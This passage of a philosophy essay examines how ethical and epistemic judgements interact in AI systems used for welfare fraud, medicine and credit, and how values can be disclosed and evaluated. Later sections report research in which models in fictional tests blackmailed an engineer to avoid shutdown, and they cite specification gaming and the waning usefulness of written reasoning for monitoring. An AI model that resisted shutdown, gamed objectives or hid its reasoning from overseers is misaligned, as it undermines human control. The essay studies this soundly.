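Considering everyone's values does not make them compatible. Suppose the city has corrected its files and can choose between two thresholds. With the lower one, it investigates 1,000 households and finds 200 frauds. With the higher one, it investigates 400 and finds 140. The city therefore catches 60 more frauds with the lower threshold but investigates 540 more innocent households, or nine for each extra fraud. A claimants' group may find this unacceptable while a taxpayers' group supports it, even if both accept the figures.

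Giving ethics and epistemology equal importance does not resolve this conflict, because it is between two moral positions. Requiring that every salient actor can inspect the values involved does not resolve it either, since people can understand a decision and still oppose it. Somebody also has to decide who counts as salient. Claimants plainly do, but landlords who lose rent when payments stop are a less obvious case. If the designers settle both the moral conflict and who counts as salient, they have more power over other people's lives than their technical skill entitles them to. An elected council would have a better claim to set the threshold, and a court could protect claimants from a majority that was indifferent to them.

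Russo and colleagues are particularly concerned about people who are vulnerable in more than one way, and they use inductive risk to think about how designers could model harm to these people. Suppose a city has equal numbers of women born abroad, men born abroad, women born in the country and men born in the country. Its model wrongly flags 8% of women born abroad and 2% of men born abroad, but 2% of women and 8% of men born in the country. An auditor who compares women with men, or people born abroad with people born in the country, will find that 5% of each group was wrongly flagged. Only an auditor who compares the combinations will notice that women born abroad are four times as likely to be wrongly flagged as men born abroad.

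But counting the combinations is not enough. Vethman et al. (2025) report the criticism that this approach to overlapping disadvantages is narrow and mainly technical, because it leads people to look for better fairness metrics. In this example, engineers could make the error rate 5% for every combination, but some errors would still do more harm than others. A household with savings can survive a month without benefits, while one without may lose its home.

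The formula for inductive risk can represent this difference. Let *A* be the harm of stopping an innocent household's payments and *R* the harm of letting a fraud continue. The city should stop payments only when the probability of fraud is above *A*/(*A* + *R*). If *R* = 1, and *A* is 3 for a household with savings and 9 for one without, the thresholds are 0.75 and 0.9. Using both thresholds would account for the greater harm to poorer households, but the city would treat two people with the same evidence against them differently. The formula cannot determine whether that is fair, so the designers would have to decide before they could program the system.

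### Deriving the ethics from the epistemology

The philosopher Dina Babushkina wants epistemology to come first. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, she classes epistemology-cum-ethics as an applied framework for designing and auditing systems, and she proposes a more theoretical approach, "ethics-through-epistemology". She starts from the view that AI is a technology of cognition, which takes over parts of people's thinking. A person who uses it to make a decision therefore needs to know what kind of reason its output provides.

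She imagines someone deciding whether to adopt an animal that they cannot see. An AI system with a reported high success rate estimates from a photograph, as a percentage, how likely the animal is to be a dog. Every wolf in the system's training pictures stood in snow, so the system relies on snow to identify wolves, but the person does not know this. The system does well on similar pictures, but it might classify a wolf on grass as a dog, and the person would bring the wolf home to their family.

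Much of the ethics of AI would ask who is to blame for what happened next. Babushkina thinks that people should pay more attention to the moment before the decision, when they can still prevent the harm. Her argument can be put in four steps:

1. A person who wants to decide responsibly has to evaluate their reasons for acting.
2. If one of those reasons comes from an AI output, they have to ask whether the output is a good reason to believe something.
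3. The answer depends on how the system produces its outputs and how those outputs relate to knowledge.
4. So moral norms for acting on AI outputs depend on epistemic norms for believing them.

In earlier work with Athanasios Votsis, she argued for "epistemo-ethical constraints", ethical limits on decisions, based on epistemic facts and norms. For the fraud model, a constraint might forbid a caseworker from stopping payments because of a score alone, since a score learned from biased files is a poor reason to believe that a particular person cheated.

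This approach suits the separation view better than epistemology-cum-ethics does. Anyone can find out, without making a moral judgement, that a system detects snow, and the moral conclusion comes afterwards. The approach also resembles Grote's proposal to give epistemology priority over ethics. But epistemology cannot supply the whole moral conclusion. If someone used the same system to sort holiday photographs, its output would be an equally weak reason to believe that an animal was a dog, but relying on it would be harmless. The two cases differ in how bad a mistake would be. Babushkina's argument supports the claim that ethics depends on epistemology, but not the stronger claim that people could work out the ethics from epistemology alone.

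Her approach also places a heavy burden on the person making the decision. She holds that AI users, unlike someone acting with a gun to their head, remain free and can get the relevant information. They may therefore be to blame for letting their own knowledge deteriorate, unless somebody deceived or forced them. This is reasonable for a city official who buys the model, but a caseworker with dozens of files a day may have no access to the training data and no time to study it. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) extend computational reliabilism in a way that helps with this problem. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, they argue that responsible assessment requires institutions to divide up the work of finding things out. The city could have auditors examine the model and tell caseworkers what they may conclude from a score, and caseworkers would then have a duty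 to stay within those limits.

### Values that follow from the method

Philosophers have mostly studied how values affect science. In the later paper *Science and Values*, Ratti and Russo (2024) argue that apparently neutral science also affects values, because its concepts and methods make some values easier to promote than others. They develop this argument for medicine and public health, and extend it to algorithms in criminal justice.

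The fraud model, for example, predicts which households receive too much money, so each month the city gets a list of people to investigate but no list of people who receive too little. Officials who began with no strong views may come to think of fairness in the benefits system mainly as catching cheats, because that is the only kind of unfairness they have figures for. An engineer could explain every score accurately and still reinforce this view.

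This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle the facts before debating the ethics, because how people established the facts may already have narrowed the debate. That narrowing does not make the facts less true, and the separation view concerns whether inspectors must make moral judgements, not whether their findings influence other people's. The city could reduce the problem by commissioning a second model that looks for underpayments.

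Mussgnug and colleagues agree that ethical and epistemic questions are closely connected, but they offer no framework because they think the connections vary too much between settings. They borrow the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's image of a "tangle", in which a scientific result is reliable because many methods, findings and institutions support and constrain one another. They argue that using AI responsibly means working it into such a tangle without weakening the rest, and that there is no blueprint for doing this.

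One of their examples concerns models that estimate poverty in the Global South, so that aid can reach the people who need it. The models often use mobile phone records, which can reveal where people go and whom they talk to. Developers admit the risk to privacy but argue that the same people benefit from better-targeted aid. Mussgnug and colleagues reply that organisations have rarely used these predictions, and that where they did, targeting aid this way did not work significantly better than giving it to certain categories of people. Meanwhile, researchers in richer countries gain skills they can use commercially.

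Here a moral argument depended on an untested factual claim. An ethicist who took the models' benefits for granted would have weighed a real loss of privacy against a gain that had hardly appeared. An engineer who measured only the models' accuracy might never have compared them with the simpler method, which does not need anyone's phone records. Working together would have helped both, although the comparison requires no moral judgement once somebody has decided what the aid is meant to achieve.

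## Whether a patient's values can change which explanation a doctor should accept

Ethicists and engineers can work together at every stage, as epistemology-cum-ethics requires, and still keep moral judgements out of the explanations they write. In *From ethics to epistemology and back again*, Pozzi and Durán (2024) share that framework's aims but go further, arguing from a single medical case that a patient's moral convictions can change what a doctor should believe and which explanation she should accept. If they are right, settling the facts before debating the ethics will not always work, because the ethical debate may change what the doctor should believe.

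### The informativeness account

Pozzi and Durán criticise what they call the informativeness account, in which knowledge about a system informs ethical judgements about it, but ethical judgements never change how people assess that knowledge. They find this pattern in *The ethics of algorithms* (2016), where Mittelstadt and colleagues map the problems that decision-making algorithms raise.

Three of the six concerns on the map are about evidence. The evidence may be inconclusive, because a correlation need not reflect a cause; inscrutable, because nobody can see how the data led to the conclusion; or misguided, because the data were flawed. Two others are moral concerns that algorithms may produce unfair outcomes and that they may change people's lives, for example by weakening their control over personal information. The sixth, traceability, is about who is responsible and belongs to both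 groups.

Pozzi and Durán identify two features of the informativeness account. The first is instrumentality, the idea that claims about knowledge help people find ethical problems. For example, if a system has found only a correlation, acting on its output may be unjustified. The second is autonomy, the idea that ethics does not influence how knowledge is assessed. Pozzi and Durán accept instrumentality but reject autonomy, because they think there is a "loop back" from ethics to epistemology.

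They claim that a moral fact can require people to reassess an explanation after it is complete. This goes beyond the claim that values guide research. It also goes beyond the claim that an explanation depends on the question someone asks, which they expect Mittelstadt and colleagues to accept.

Mittelstadt and colleagues did not deny this but omitted it, so the informativeness account reflects a gap in the literature more than a view they defended. Grote comes closer to defending the account in *Machine learning in healthcare and the methodological priority of epistemology over ethics* (2024), which traces moral problems such as paternalism to the difficulty of drawing conclusions from a model's outputs.

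### The transfusion case

In Pozzi and Durán's thought experiment, a system analyses a photograph of a mole and reports an 89% chance of melanoma, citing the mole's asymmetry and 8 mm length. It recommends chemotherapy, with an explanation that fits the doctor's other medical knowledge. Pozzi and Durán stipulate that the system is reliable and that the doctor is in no position to check or reject its output. She is justified in believing that output under Durán's computational reliabilism.

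Chemotherapy often causes anaemia, which doctors sometimes treat with a blood transfusion. This patient refuses transfusions because of their values. Pozzi and Durán conclude that the doctor may still believe that chemotherapy is the best treatment biologically, but not that it is the best overall. They want the system to take the refusal into account and produce a new recommendation, such as surgery, with a new explanation.

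Their argument can be put in six steps:

1. At first, the doctor is justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment and in accepting the system's explanation of why.
2. She then learns that the patient refuses transfusions, which chemotherapy may make necessary.
3. The best treatment is the one that is best for the patient's health, and health includes moral and social matters as well as biological ones.
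4. So she is no longer justified in believing that chemotherapy is the best treatment.
5. A doctor who should no longer believe a claim should no longer accept an explanation of why it is true.
6. So a moral feature of the case has changed which explanation she should accept.

The first premise is a stipulation, but it is not obvious what would make a treatment recommendation correct. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) notes that accuracy is a better measure for diagnoses than for treatment recommendations. A biopsy can show whether a mole is cancerous, but no test can show that chemotherapy is "best" until somebody has decided how to weigh a longer life against months of sickness. The system's recommendation therefore depended on a value judgement before the patient said anything. Someone who holds the separation view would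 ask the designers to state their standard, which would turn the recommendation into a factual claim such as "chemotherapy gives the longest expected survival".

The second premise is also about a fact. The doctor can use the refusal as evidence without sharing the patient's values, and it may change even the biological answer. Suppose 70% of chemotherapy patients survive for five years when transfusions are available, against 65% of surgery patients. One in five chemotherapy patients needs a transfusion, and only 30% of those who need one and refuse it survive. This patient's chance of survival with chemotherapy is

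0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%,

so surgery is now the better option for survival alone. A weak heart could have changed the doctor's recommendation in the same way.

If only one chemotherapy patient in 20 needed a transfusion, this patient's chance of survival would be 68% with chemotherapy, still higher than with surgery. The patient might choose surgery anyway, to reduce the risk of having to refuse a transfusion and die. Pozzi and Durán need a case like this, where the patient's values matter for more than predicting survival.

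### Two claims about the best treatment

The main objection to their argument is that "best treatment for the tumour" and "best treatment for this patient" are different claims. Even when the refusal changes the second, it may leave the first alone:

| Claim | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|
| The mole is a melanoma | None |
| Chemotherapy is the treatment most likely to destroy the tumour | None |
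| Chemotherapy is the best treatment for this patient | The doctor should now doubt or reject it |
| The doctor should start chemotherapy | The doctor should reject it |

If the system explained why chemotherapy is most likely to destroy the tumour, the patient's refusal does not make that explanation any worse. The doctor would need it again if the patient changed their mind. She also needs an explanation of which treatment suits this patient, and that one has to mention the refusal. The fifth premise may be true, but it gives her no reason to reject the first explanation, because she can still believe that chemotherapy is most likely to destroy the tumour.

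Pozzi and Durán themselves distinguish the biologically best treatment from the overall best one. They reply that doctors should care about health in a wide sense, citing the World Health Organization's definition of health as complete physical, mental and social well-being. If the doctor was asking about health in this sense from the start, the patient's refusal did not change her question.

They are right that a doctor who thought only about tumours would be a bad doctor. But if her question was always the wider one, the system's explanation was already incomplete, because it left out what the patient would accept. The patient's refusal is then missing evidence, like an unrecorded allergy. Either the doctor's question has changed or her evidence has, and she does not have to judge evidence by moral standards in either case.

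The wide definition of health is open to moral dispute. Pozzi and Durán mention approaches in medical ethics that put physical well-being ahead of personal values, but they do not argue against these approaches. A doctor who took such an approach could agree with Pozzi and Durán about every fact of the case and still disagree about which treatment to call best.

Pozzi and Durán also say that, on the informativeness account, the doctor would remain morally justified in giving chemotherapy. This does not follow, because someone can keep ethics out of the assessment of evidence and still think it wrong to treat patients against their will.

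The refusal makes no difference to an inspection of the system either. An engineer explaining how the system reached its recommendation would give the same faithful explanation before and after the patient spoke. A good explanation would include the fact that the system has no input for patients' wishes, so the doctor would know to ask about them herself. The engineer could also add such an input. The patient could then decide how much risk of transfusion is acceptable, and the system could exclude treatments above that limit and rank the rest as before.

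### Whether higher stakes can take away knowledge

Some philosophers hold that practical stakes affect what a person is justified in believing, a view called pragmatic encroachment. Lloyd (2026), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, gives the example of a host who makes two similar-looking sandwiches, one with peanut butter and one without nuts, and remembers putting the nut-free one on the right. Ordinarily, we would say the host knows which is which. But if a guest then turns out to have a severe peanut allergy, pragmatic encroachment implies that the host may no longer know, even though the host's memory is as good as before.

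Fantl and McGrath (2012), in *Pragmatic Encroachment*, defend a related claim about reasons for belief. They imagine someone lying in bed at one in the morning, relying on software to back up a paper on which their career depends. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can use a claim as a reason without being certain of it.
2. If "the file is backed up" is a good enough reason to believe that the file will be there tomorrow, it is also a good enough reason to believe that checking is a waste of time.
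3. It is then also a good enough reason to stay in bed.
4. But if enough depends on the file, someone who is less than certain should get up and check.
5. So when the stakes are high, the claim is not a good enough reason for any of these conclusions, although the same evidence would suffice if less were at stake.

Rejecting the first step would leave people with hardly any reasons, because they are certain of very little. Evidentialists, who think that justified belief depends only on evidence, can reject the third step. As Lloyd explains, they say that the host still knows which sandwich is nut-free and that only the right action has changed. So they have to accept that knowing something does not always justify acting on it.

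Pragmatic encroachment would extend Rudner's point about accepting hypotheses to belief and knowledge, but it does little to support Pozzi and Durán's argument. Higher stakes only raise the amount of evidence required, so the host could regain knowledge by checking the filling. But more evidence that chemotherapy destroys the tumour would not make the treatment acceptable to someone who refuses transfusions.

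The patient's values could raise the standard of evidence the doctor should require before accepting a different claim, that a treatment does not lead to transfusions. Suppose none of the first 50 patients on a new drug needed one. If the true risk were 6%, there would still be about a 5% chance of this result (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). Most patients might find it reassuring enough, but this one has reason to want more data. The doctor can still follow Jeffrey's advice by telling the patient the figures and letting them decide.

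### The patient as a mere source of information

Pozzi and Durán also argue that the system wrongs the patient. They rely on the philosopher Miranda Fricker, who calls wrongs done to people in their capacity as knowers "epistemic injustice". Fricker distinguishes between informants, who tell others something, and sources of information, from which others work something out. A doctor who reads a blood test uses the patient as a source of information, which is harmless. Epistemic objectification means treating a person only as a source, so that what the person says does not count.

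In the transfusion case, the system can measure the patient's mole but cannot use the patient's refusal as input, so it repeats its recommendation when the patient refuses again. Fricker attributes epistemic objectification to the listener's prejudice. Because a program has no prejudices, Pozzi and Durán extend her idea to systems whose design prevents patients from contributing what they know.

In the Epistemic Injustice in Healthcare Project's *Automated epistemic objectification in healthcare* (2024), Pozzi gives two reasons why a doctor may find it hard to listen to the patient and ignore the system. Doctors may depend on the system so heavily that they cannot in practice override it, and rejecting its recommendation does not tell them what to do instead.

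These are good reasons to worry about a hospital that runs this way, but the fault lies in the hospital's arrangements, not in the informativeness account. A designer who accepted that account could still give patients a way to record the treatments they refuse. The objection is also about how people use the system, and ignoring a patient does not make an explanation of the tumour false.

### Opioid-risk scores

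Pozzi and Durán cite real systems to show that such dependence on software is plausible. American prescription drug monitoring programmes record prescriptions for controlled drugs, including opioid painkillers. Bamboo Health's NarxCare turns a patient's record into scores, including one for overdose risk. According to Pozzi and Durán, doctors cannot see how such systems classify patients, and in practice the scores replace doctors' judgement. *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (Pozzi 2023) describes Kathryn, a woman in acute pain whom doctors refused medication because of a high score.

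The company describes its product differently. Bamboo Health (2022) cites an independent study that found NarxCare to be an effective "initial universal prescription opioid-risk screener". Its *Understanding NarxCare* (2023) includes a disclaimer that clinicians should not let the overdose score replace their own judgement. Clinicians may still defer to the score, however, especially if they fear trouble for ignoring a high one.

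In 2023 the Center for U.S. Policy petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to take NarxCare's overdose score off the market as an unproven medical device. Axios' *FDA weighs when software becomes a medical device* (2023) reported that treating NarxCare as a device could bring the agency into conflict with state laws. The FDA rejected the petition on procedural grounds, according to Pain News Network's *Researchers Say Opioid Risk Tool Has ‘Too Many False Alarms’*, so it did not decide whether the score works.

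The risk scores are better evidence of misplaced trust than of values changing an explanation. Pozzi's (2024) dissertation, *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, describes a doctor who by default believes a risk score over what a patient says. A patient who says "I take these pills as prescribed" is giving evidence about what the score is meant to predict, whereas the patient who refuses transfusions is telling the doctor what kind of outcome to aim for. A doctor who ignores the first patient may get the facts wrong, and we can see that without making a moral judgement.

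### What critics and Pozzi have said since

Hummel (2026) argues in *Privilege Under Review* that people who allege epistemic injustice must give evidence of it. A doctor may believe a score over a patient because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on machines. That is a mistake, but without prejudice or some similar feature it is not clearly an epistemic injustice. Giving someone's word less weight can be right if the system is more accurate and the person lacks relevant knowledge. For example, airline passengers care a great deal about landing safely, but most are not qualified to say how to fly the plane.

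Hummel nevertheless accepts that NarxCare is a case of epistemic injustice. In one validation study of part of the system, the patients it flagged too readily were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain. Clinicians more or less have to use the scores, so these displace better information. Hummel's judgement depends on evidence of inaccuracy, which researchers can collect whatever they think about opioids.

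Hummel also distinguishes constructing a medical problem, which includes deciding what matters and which outcomes to aim for, from solving the problem once people have constructed it. In the transfusion case, the patient's refusal is part of constructing the problem, where the patient has more authority than any system. But the patient's convictions are not evidence about whether chemotherapy shrinks the tumour, which is part of solving the problem. A hospital can therefore let patients' values set the aim without letting those values decide what the evidence shows.

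In practice the two tasks can overlap. Hummel warns that doctors who use a risk score may come to see reducing prescriptions as the goal. Demanding evidence can also be unjust if people define evidence too narrowly. Established tests do not detect the symptoms of fibromyalgia, so a doctor who trusted only the tests would dismiss the main evidence of a patient's illness.

Another disagreement is about how much epistemic justice matters. In *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026) argue that epistemic justice helps people keep control of medical systems. Hummel replies that people could fully control a system and still decide that another value, such as a patient's physical welfare, mattered more in a particular case.

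Pozzi's later work gives doctors a more active role than the transfusion case does. With Sand and Jongsma, she imagines a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. A system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but Dr Parker prefers to monitor the patient, who is worried about these drugs after bad experiences with them. Pozzi and colleagues argue against any general rule, whether to defer to the system, overrule it or ask a second doctor. Dr Parker might, for example, settle on a short course of the drug. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override it, but Pozzi and colleagues point out that such provisions do not specify when a doctor should.

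They add that a medical system's output rarely settles a decision by itself. This weakens the 2024 argument, which assumed that the doctor could not contest the output. Dr Parker can accept the system's explanation of why a full dose best prevents further clots and still choose a short course because of the patient's worries. But she needs to know what the system's designers counted as a good outcome. If they gave clots much more weight than bleeding, "recommended treatment" may mean something different to them than to her patient.

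## Whether the value judgements can themselves be inspected

Dr Parker could ask the designers how much weight they gave to clots and to bleeding. Many people who think value judgements are unavoidable in machine learning recommend this kind of disclosure. Patients could then allow for the priorities of a medical system's makers, as readers can allow for a newspaper's known political slant.

In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning*, Nyrup (2022) argues that disclosure works better for some value-laden decisions than for others. He calls a decision value-laden if someone could reasonably have decided differently and the alternatives would have different effects on things people care about. By this definition, an engineer may make a value-laden decision by accepting a default setting without considering the alternatives. This is a problem for disclosure because the engineer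 has no judgement to report.

### Disclosing motives and disclosing effects

Nyrup distinguishes two kinds of value disclosure. Retrospective disclosure means telling people which values motivated or influenced a decision. Prospective disclosure means telling them how relying on the result could affect things they value, and which values would justify relying on it.

The designers of the blood-thinner system would make a retrospective disclosure if they said they had concentrated on clots because their hospital had missed several. They would make a prospective disclosure if they said that 1,000 patients who follow the system's advice will have 10 fewer clots and 15 more serious bleeds than 1,000 patients whom doctors only monitor. A patient can use those figures without knowing the designers' motives.

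Disclosure of either kind works only if the designers can put the information into words, the right people receive it, and those people can understand and use it. Prospective disclosure is often hard to put into words because the designers must predict consequences. People also mean different things by words such as "health" and "justice", so even a sincere disclosure can mislead.

Betz proposes that experts report their uncertainties and leave the value judgements to others, which would make much of this unnecessary. Nyrup replies that experts make too many choices to analyse more than a few, that the public may not understand the technical language of uncertainty, and that some expertise consists of habits that experts cannot fully describe. He thinks heatmaps and similar explanation methods have much the same limits.

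### Sales figures, medical spending and a ruler

Nyrup considers three sources of value-ladenness: problem formulation (turning a vague aim into a problem that a computer can solve), inductive risk and specification gaming. He thinks retrospective disclosure is well suited only to problem formulation.

His example, from Passi and Barocas, is a company that wants a model to find good job applicants. The designers could ask managers to rate CVs for teamwork, but the ratings might be unreliable and reflect the managers' prejudices. They could instead use sales figures, which are easy to measure but capture only part of what makes a good employee. Designers who choose sales figures know they have done so and can explain why they chose them and what they rejected. An applicant who learns this can object that the job depends mostly on teamwork.

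Nyrup's example of inductive risk is a system that helped choose patients for American public health programmes. Its designers used healthcare spending as a measure of how much care people needed. Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that this put Black patients at a disadvantage, because they tended to have less money to spend on healthcare than other patients who were equally ill.

A hypothetical example shows why the designers' account of their choices might not reveal that a model overlooks patients who need care. Suppose there are 1,000 white and 1,000 Black patients, and 200 in each group need extra care. All 200 of those white patients spend enough to qualify, but only 120 of the Black patients do. A model that predicts spending perfectly makes no errors according to the designers' records, yet it leaves out 80 Black patients who need care. Even if the designers disclosed that they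 count a missed patient as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would make no difference, because according to their records the model missed nobody. Finding the 80 patients requires comparing the model's choices with separate data on how ill people are.

Nyrup concludes that managing inductive risk also requires prospective disclosure. He is right about the example, but his two categories overlap. Using spending to stand for medical need is a problem formulation, just like using sales figures to stand for good work. If the company had given women the poorest sales territories, the sales figures would also have hidden a disadvantage that the designers never considered. Retrospective disclosure therefore works for a choice in either category if the designers understood its effects.

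In specification gaming, a system satisfies the formal statement of a problem in a way its designers did not want. One program that played a computer game learned to crash the game just before it lost. Another, trained to classify skin lesions, learned that the malignant ones in its training photographs were more likely to have a ruler beside them. The designers did not choose the ruler as a criterion, so they could not have included it in an honest statement of their values.

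These examples, such as diagnosing cancer from a ruler, are failures whatever one's values. Nyrup suggests that a system could also find a solution that favours one of several reasonable interpretations of a goal. Suppose a clinic asks a program to schedule ten patients so that the average wait is as short as possible. Nine need ten minutes each and one needs an hour. If the clinic sees the nine first, the average wait is 45 minutes and the patient with the long appointment waits 90. If that patient goes first, the average wait is 90 minutes. The program will therefore put patients with complicated problems last every day, even if the designers never thought about them.

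Whether this counts as gaming depends on what the clinic owes those patients. An engineer can report the pattern without answering that question, but the values a clinic needs to know about may not appear in any decision the designers remember making. Prospective disclosure would help only after somebody has noticed the pattern, and Nyrup points out that surprising solutions may have subtle effects that are hard to notice or explain.

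### Published values for chatbots

Some chatbot developers now publish the values they want their models to have. *Claude's Constitution* describes the character and values that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Anthropic also uses the document in training and acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match it.

In Nyrup's terms, this is mostly retrospective disclosure. People can read what Anthropic wants and object to it. An inspector can also compare Claude's behaviour with the document without agreeing with the values in it. But people who use Claude need to know whether it behaves as the document describes, including in situations its training did not cover.

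In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how far such training carries over. Their tests placed models in fictional dilemmas where they acted on their own and sometimes did serious wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In one experiment, they trained an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations much like those in the tests. Its rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples were more likely to include the AI's ethical reasoning, and to about 1% with a larger set of such examples.

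The researchers got the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much text by using conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This is a better sign that the training carries over, because advising someone in a chat is very different from acting alone, as the model does in the tests. The model also did better on a separate automated assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

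When Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations resembling the tests, the model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than later models did. A company that published only the blackmail result would be telling the truth, but readers could easily draw the wrong conclusion, as they can from fairwashed explanations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training of this kind can make misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much.

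The researchers also found that a published statement leaves out some of the choices that determine what a model learns. To produce the advice conversations, Claude compared each draft answer with the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit. Skipping this step raised the rate of misbehaviour from about 1% to 19%. What the model learned therefore depended on an earlier model's interpretation of the constitution as well as on the text Anthropic published.

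A related experiment gives a reason to publish such statements anyway. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values before the usual training in good behaviour. Two models given identical training in good behaviour could end up with different values if the earlier documents described different intentions. Someone who saw only the later training examples could not have predicted the difference. Knowing the intended values therefore helps predict a model's actual values, but it is not enough, because the model may not adopt the intended ones.

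In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is less optimistic than the best results of Kutasov and colleagues might suggest. The update begins with a shift by Anthropic's interpretability researchers from their old aim of fully understanding networks to immediate safety work. Lindsey writes that alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some methods generalize much better than others but did not show that any method makes a published statement a reliable description of a model.

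Lindsey also worries that it is becoming harder to find problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is less useful for monitoring than that of an earlier model. Inspectors therefore increasingly need to examine activations inside the network. Disclosing a model's values in advance depends on this technical work, because a tendency has to be found before anyone can warn the public about it.

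### What the law requires companies to explain

Law can settle one value judgement in advance by stating what an explanation is for. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes without human involvement and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing a loan. It makes exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorises. Where the exception is based on a contract or consent, the person can still give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

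Article 22 does not mention a right to an explanation, but Recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, does. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) describe a long dispute about whether the right therefore exists. They assume that it does to some extent, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly in February 2025, in a case about an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It relied on Article 15, which gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that the company had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough.

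The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds an explicit right to an explanation for people affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems. Article 86 requires the organisation using the system to give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the 2024 text, it was to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems.

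A bank that is legally required to help people contest its decisions has less freedom than one that may choose any purpose for its explanations. It cannot judge an explanation letter by whether applicants find it soothing, or hide a penalty for being a woman by comparing a woman it refused only with women it accepted. The legal requirement also means that engineers do not have to decide whether applicants deserve the means to object.

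State and colleagues note that neither the GDPR nor the official guidelines on it specify the content or form of an explanation, so choices such as which reference group to use remain open. Someone still has to decide which elements of a decision are the "main" ones under the AI Act, and a bank that wants to conceal something may choose differently from the applicant.

Official guidance can recommend including a value judgement in an explanation. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of European data protection authorities, gave the example of a lender that rejects someone because of a credit score. It suggested the lender tell the applicant that the scoring process "helps them make fair and responsible lending decisions". An engineer can check how the score works, but whether the lending is fair is partly a moral question. The lender could leave this statement out and still explain the decision,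 because it reassures the applicant but doesn't help explain how the model reached its result.

State and colleagues showed legal experts several kinds of explanation, including SHAP, for an invented credit decision, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. They did not agree that any one method complied with the GDPR, and their opinion of an explanation depended closely on whether it would help people exercise their rights. The sample is too small to show what lawyers in general think, but the answers fit the view that faithfulness is not enough for a legal explanation.

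The study also raised the conflict between the company's interests and the applicant's. Recital 63 of the GDPR protects trade secrets and intellectual property, but under the guidelines companies may not use this protection to refuse all information. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the court required a company that claims a trade secret to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. A public body therefore makes the value judgement, rather than the company or its engineers.

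### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have negotiated agreements with outside evaluators on what the evaluators may examine and what the public may learn. No court or regulator sets these terms.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. It wanted evaluators to examine this information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it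 can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

The first results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its most general conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions.

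In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will study model internals mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe work whose results the public will see. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further terms from Apollo Research.

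| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Six people with access like an employee's | Six weeks with a handful of models and their unedited written reasoning | Six people for four months, with access limited to what the assessment needs |
| Scope | Risk assessments, including one on how far AI speeds up research | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Whether models try to undermine human control, and whether anyone would notice |
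| What the company may remove | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| What evaluators may say about the limits | Whether the company removed anything and whether findings depended on it | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions | How removals affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

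### Which terms rest on values

A term is based on technical need if evaluators could not do the work safely or correctly without it, and on values if the company could drop it but keeps it because something else, such as secrecy, matters more to the company. Most of the terms involve both.

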